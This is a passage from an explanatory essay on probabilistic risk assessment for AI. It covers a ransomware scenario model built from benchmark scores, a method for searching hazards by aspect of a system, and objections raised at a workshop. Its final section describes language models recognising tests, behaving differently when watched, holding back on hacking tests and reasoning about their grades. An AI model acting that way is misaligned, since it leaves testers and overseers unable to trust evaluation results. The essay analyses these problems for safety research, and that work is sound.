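As a check, the researchers scale up the ransom part to all ransomware criminals and get about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. That is mildly reassuring, but the check does not cover recovery costs, which make up about 80 percent of the damage. The recovery figure may be too high because it comes from a survey that asked companies about their most significant attack.

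The estimate is also much less certain than a single figure suggests. With every step at the bottom of its range, an attack would succeed about 1 time in 900, and with every step at the top, 43 percent of the time. Neither extreme is likely unless the estimates share an error, for instance because the experts misjudge how well small companies defend themselves. Multiplying the most likely values has another flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. The most likely number of groups is 10, but the range runs from 1 to 40. If those were the limits, the formula they use for such quantities would give an average of

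(1 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6 = 13.5.

For their main results they therefore draw 100,000 random samples from the ranges instead of multiplying single values.

### Adding the AI

Murray and colleagues use two sets of test problems to estimate what AI changes. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor in the ransomware model would change if criminals had an AI that could solve problems up to a given difficulty. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of the ten factors at each of five difficulty levels, and gave a range and a reason for each. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

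The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and relied on it alone for the other eight scenarios. For the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminals, were up to 70 percent lower. At some levels of AI ability, the human experts predicted an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the model did.

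The simulated experts estimated that this kind of attack would cause between $9 million and $1.7 billion in damage a year if criminals had the best AI of October 2025, and between $30 million and $2.9 billion if they had an AI that solves the hardest problems in the tests. Almost all of the first range falls within the second. In two of the nine scenarios, they expected the 2025 AI to reduce the damage, partly because unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps most.

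The nine steps are all events in a company's computer network, not inside the AI model, and the AI enters the calculation only as a test score that changes their probabilities. This avoids the problem of finding parts in a neural network, much like treating the camera network as one event, M. But M is a failure of the camera network, whereas the AI that helps write ransomware is doing what its user asked. The scenario model estimates what people could do with the AI, but it does not help find out how or why the AI itself might go wrong.

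The calculation also leaves out attackers' ability to adapt. In the table, halving the chance of breaking in, from 60 to 30 percent, halves the yearly damage to $51 million. But criminals, unlike a pump with one failure mode removed, can look for an alternative. If they can no longer exploit software flaws, they may buy stolen passwords. If that worked half the time, the damage would fall only to about $85 million. Murray and colleagues also leave out new defences and assume that criminals get past every safeguard on the AI. They suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the chance of getting past the safeguards. As the chatbot example shows, that chance would depend on how hard people try.

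### Searching for hazards by aspect

A scenario model covers only the scenarios that someone chose. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, aims to make the search for scenarios more systematic. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through aspects of the AI system, classified under four headings: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what it has access to and can act on) and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, they ask what harm it could lead to, whether it is a bottleneck on the way to harm, and how it combines with other aspects. They consider incompetence as well as competence, since a model can be dangerous because it gives bad medical advice or because it gives good advice on making poisons.

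The assessors trace paths forward from the system's aspects to possible harms, and backward from the harms to the aspects that would make them possible. A cause-consequence diagram also combines these two directions. Murray and colleagues say the aspect method is systematic but may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Unlike a part in a fault tree, an aspect such as "knowledge of chemistry" has no defined connection to the rest of the model, and no one can say how often it fails.

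Since failure records are lacking, the method uses bands that each span orders of magnitude instead of exact probabilities. The assessors combine a likelihood band with a level of harm, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to place each scenario on a ten-level scale of risk. Murray and colleagues report the suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it).

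Estimating each term as a range avoids false precision, but multiplying the ranges quickly widens the result. An assessor who knows each of the three terms only to within a factor of ten knows their product only to within a factor of 1,000. That may be enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but it would rarely show whether a risk is just above or below a legal limit. The formula also describes misuse, so an unintended harm would need a different middle term.

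### Failures that nobody can bound

Jackson and colleagues, who want these methods to succeed, give the most detailed list of objections. They drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and their co-authors include Wisakanto and several of the researchers who worked on the ransomware model. They argue that risk assessment works in the nuclear and aerospace industries because engineers there can specify the ways a system fails and put bounds on them. They say this condition "does not hold" for the most advanced AI systems.

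If the list of scenarios is incomplete, the estimate of total risk is too low by an unknown amount. Workshop participants suggested that many current risk models therefore give only a lower bound. A lower bound can still help someone decide which defence to pay for first, because risk models that give different dollar estimates of the damage may still rank the same defence as most effective. But a regulator deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release needs an upper bound, which an incomplete list of scenarios can't provide.

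Another problem is that most current models treat the steps as independent, even though ten estimates form 45 pairs that might be related. Abilities tend to improve together, so an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, and treating the two steps as independent makes the attack look less likely to succeed than it is. The ransomware model partly addresses this by making each step conditional on the previous one and on the AI's test score.

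Jackson and colleagues compare the scenario models with their own proposal, which uses a Bayesian network to judge whether AI-enabled cyberattacks have crossed a risk threshold. Murray and colleagues also write their scenarios as Bayesian networks, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

| | Scenario models | Bayesian network for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What the diagram shows | the steps of one kind of attack | the factors that together determine the risk, including defences |
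| Main use | finding the step where a defence helps most | deciding when to pause a release or require an audit |
| Main weakness | covers only the chosen scenarios | tables grow exponentially, with little data to fill them |

The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The scenario models are also static. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models side by side, as in climate science, where agreement between models with different assumptions justifies more confidence.

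Analysts cannot yet check risk models for AI against the disasters they are meant to predict, because those disasters have not happened. The *Reactor Safety Study* had the same difficulty in 1975, but its analysts could use failure records for valves and pumps. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking AI risk models one piece at a time. For example, a randomised trial could measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI model than without one, and analysts could compare the result with the risk model's estimate.

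They group their research priorities by theme and do not rank them. The priorities include common standards for reporting test results, tests designed for specific scenarios, and ways to judge how much of the total risk a set of scenarios covers. They say the most important near-term step is to set up institutional arrangements that let people repeatedly build, check and revise risk models. They would not let an organisation audit a developer it also works for.

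### When a model can recognise a test

The number a tester gives for the camera network is valid only if the test demands resemble real ones. If they do, the network cannot respond to them differently. A language model, however, may detect that it is being tested and respond differently, which can make the test misleading even if the questions are realistic.

Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when people were testing it. In September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model. The warning says that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness. The card also has a section on what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, in which a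 model reasons in writing about the grade or reward it will get.

A model that recognises a test may behave exactly as it would otherwise. But a tester who can't rule out a difference has to discount the evidence. Suppose a model passes 3,330 tests without a dangerous action. By the rule of three, the failure rate is then at most about 9 in 10,000. If the model recognised 90 percent of the tests and might have behaved better because of it, only the other 333 count as evidence about ordinary use. In general, with n clean tests of which the model recognises a share a, the bound becomes

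3 / (n × (1 − a)),

which here is about 9 in 1,000, ten times weaker. As a approaches 1, the tests stop showing anything about behaviour in use, however many there are. The tester also has to estimate a. Counting the times a model mentions a test in its written reasoning gives only a minimum, since it may recognise others without mentioning them.

A scenario model underestimates the damage if an AI model holds back on a hacking test and gets a lower score, and it underestimates the chance of an accident if the AI model behaves unusually well in a test of its conduct. Jackson and colleagues also warn that using AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are can lead to circular reasoning. In the ransomware study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both supplied estimates and set the level of current ability on Cybench. Its estimates were not necessarily skewed, but only the ransomware scenario had a panel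 of human experts to compare them with.

Testers can try to make tests harder to distinguish from real work. Workshop participants welcomed open-ended tests in realistic settings, such as the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses for cyberattack tests. Records of actual use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they exist only after release, and reports of cyberattacks often omit whether the attackers used AI.
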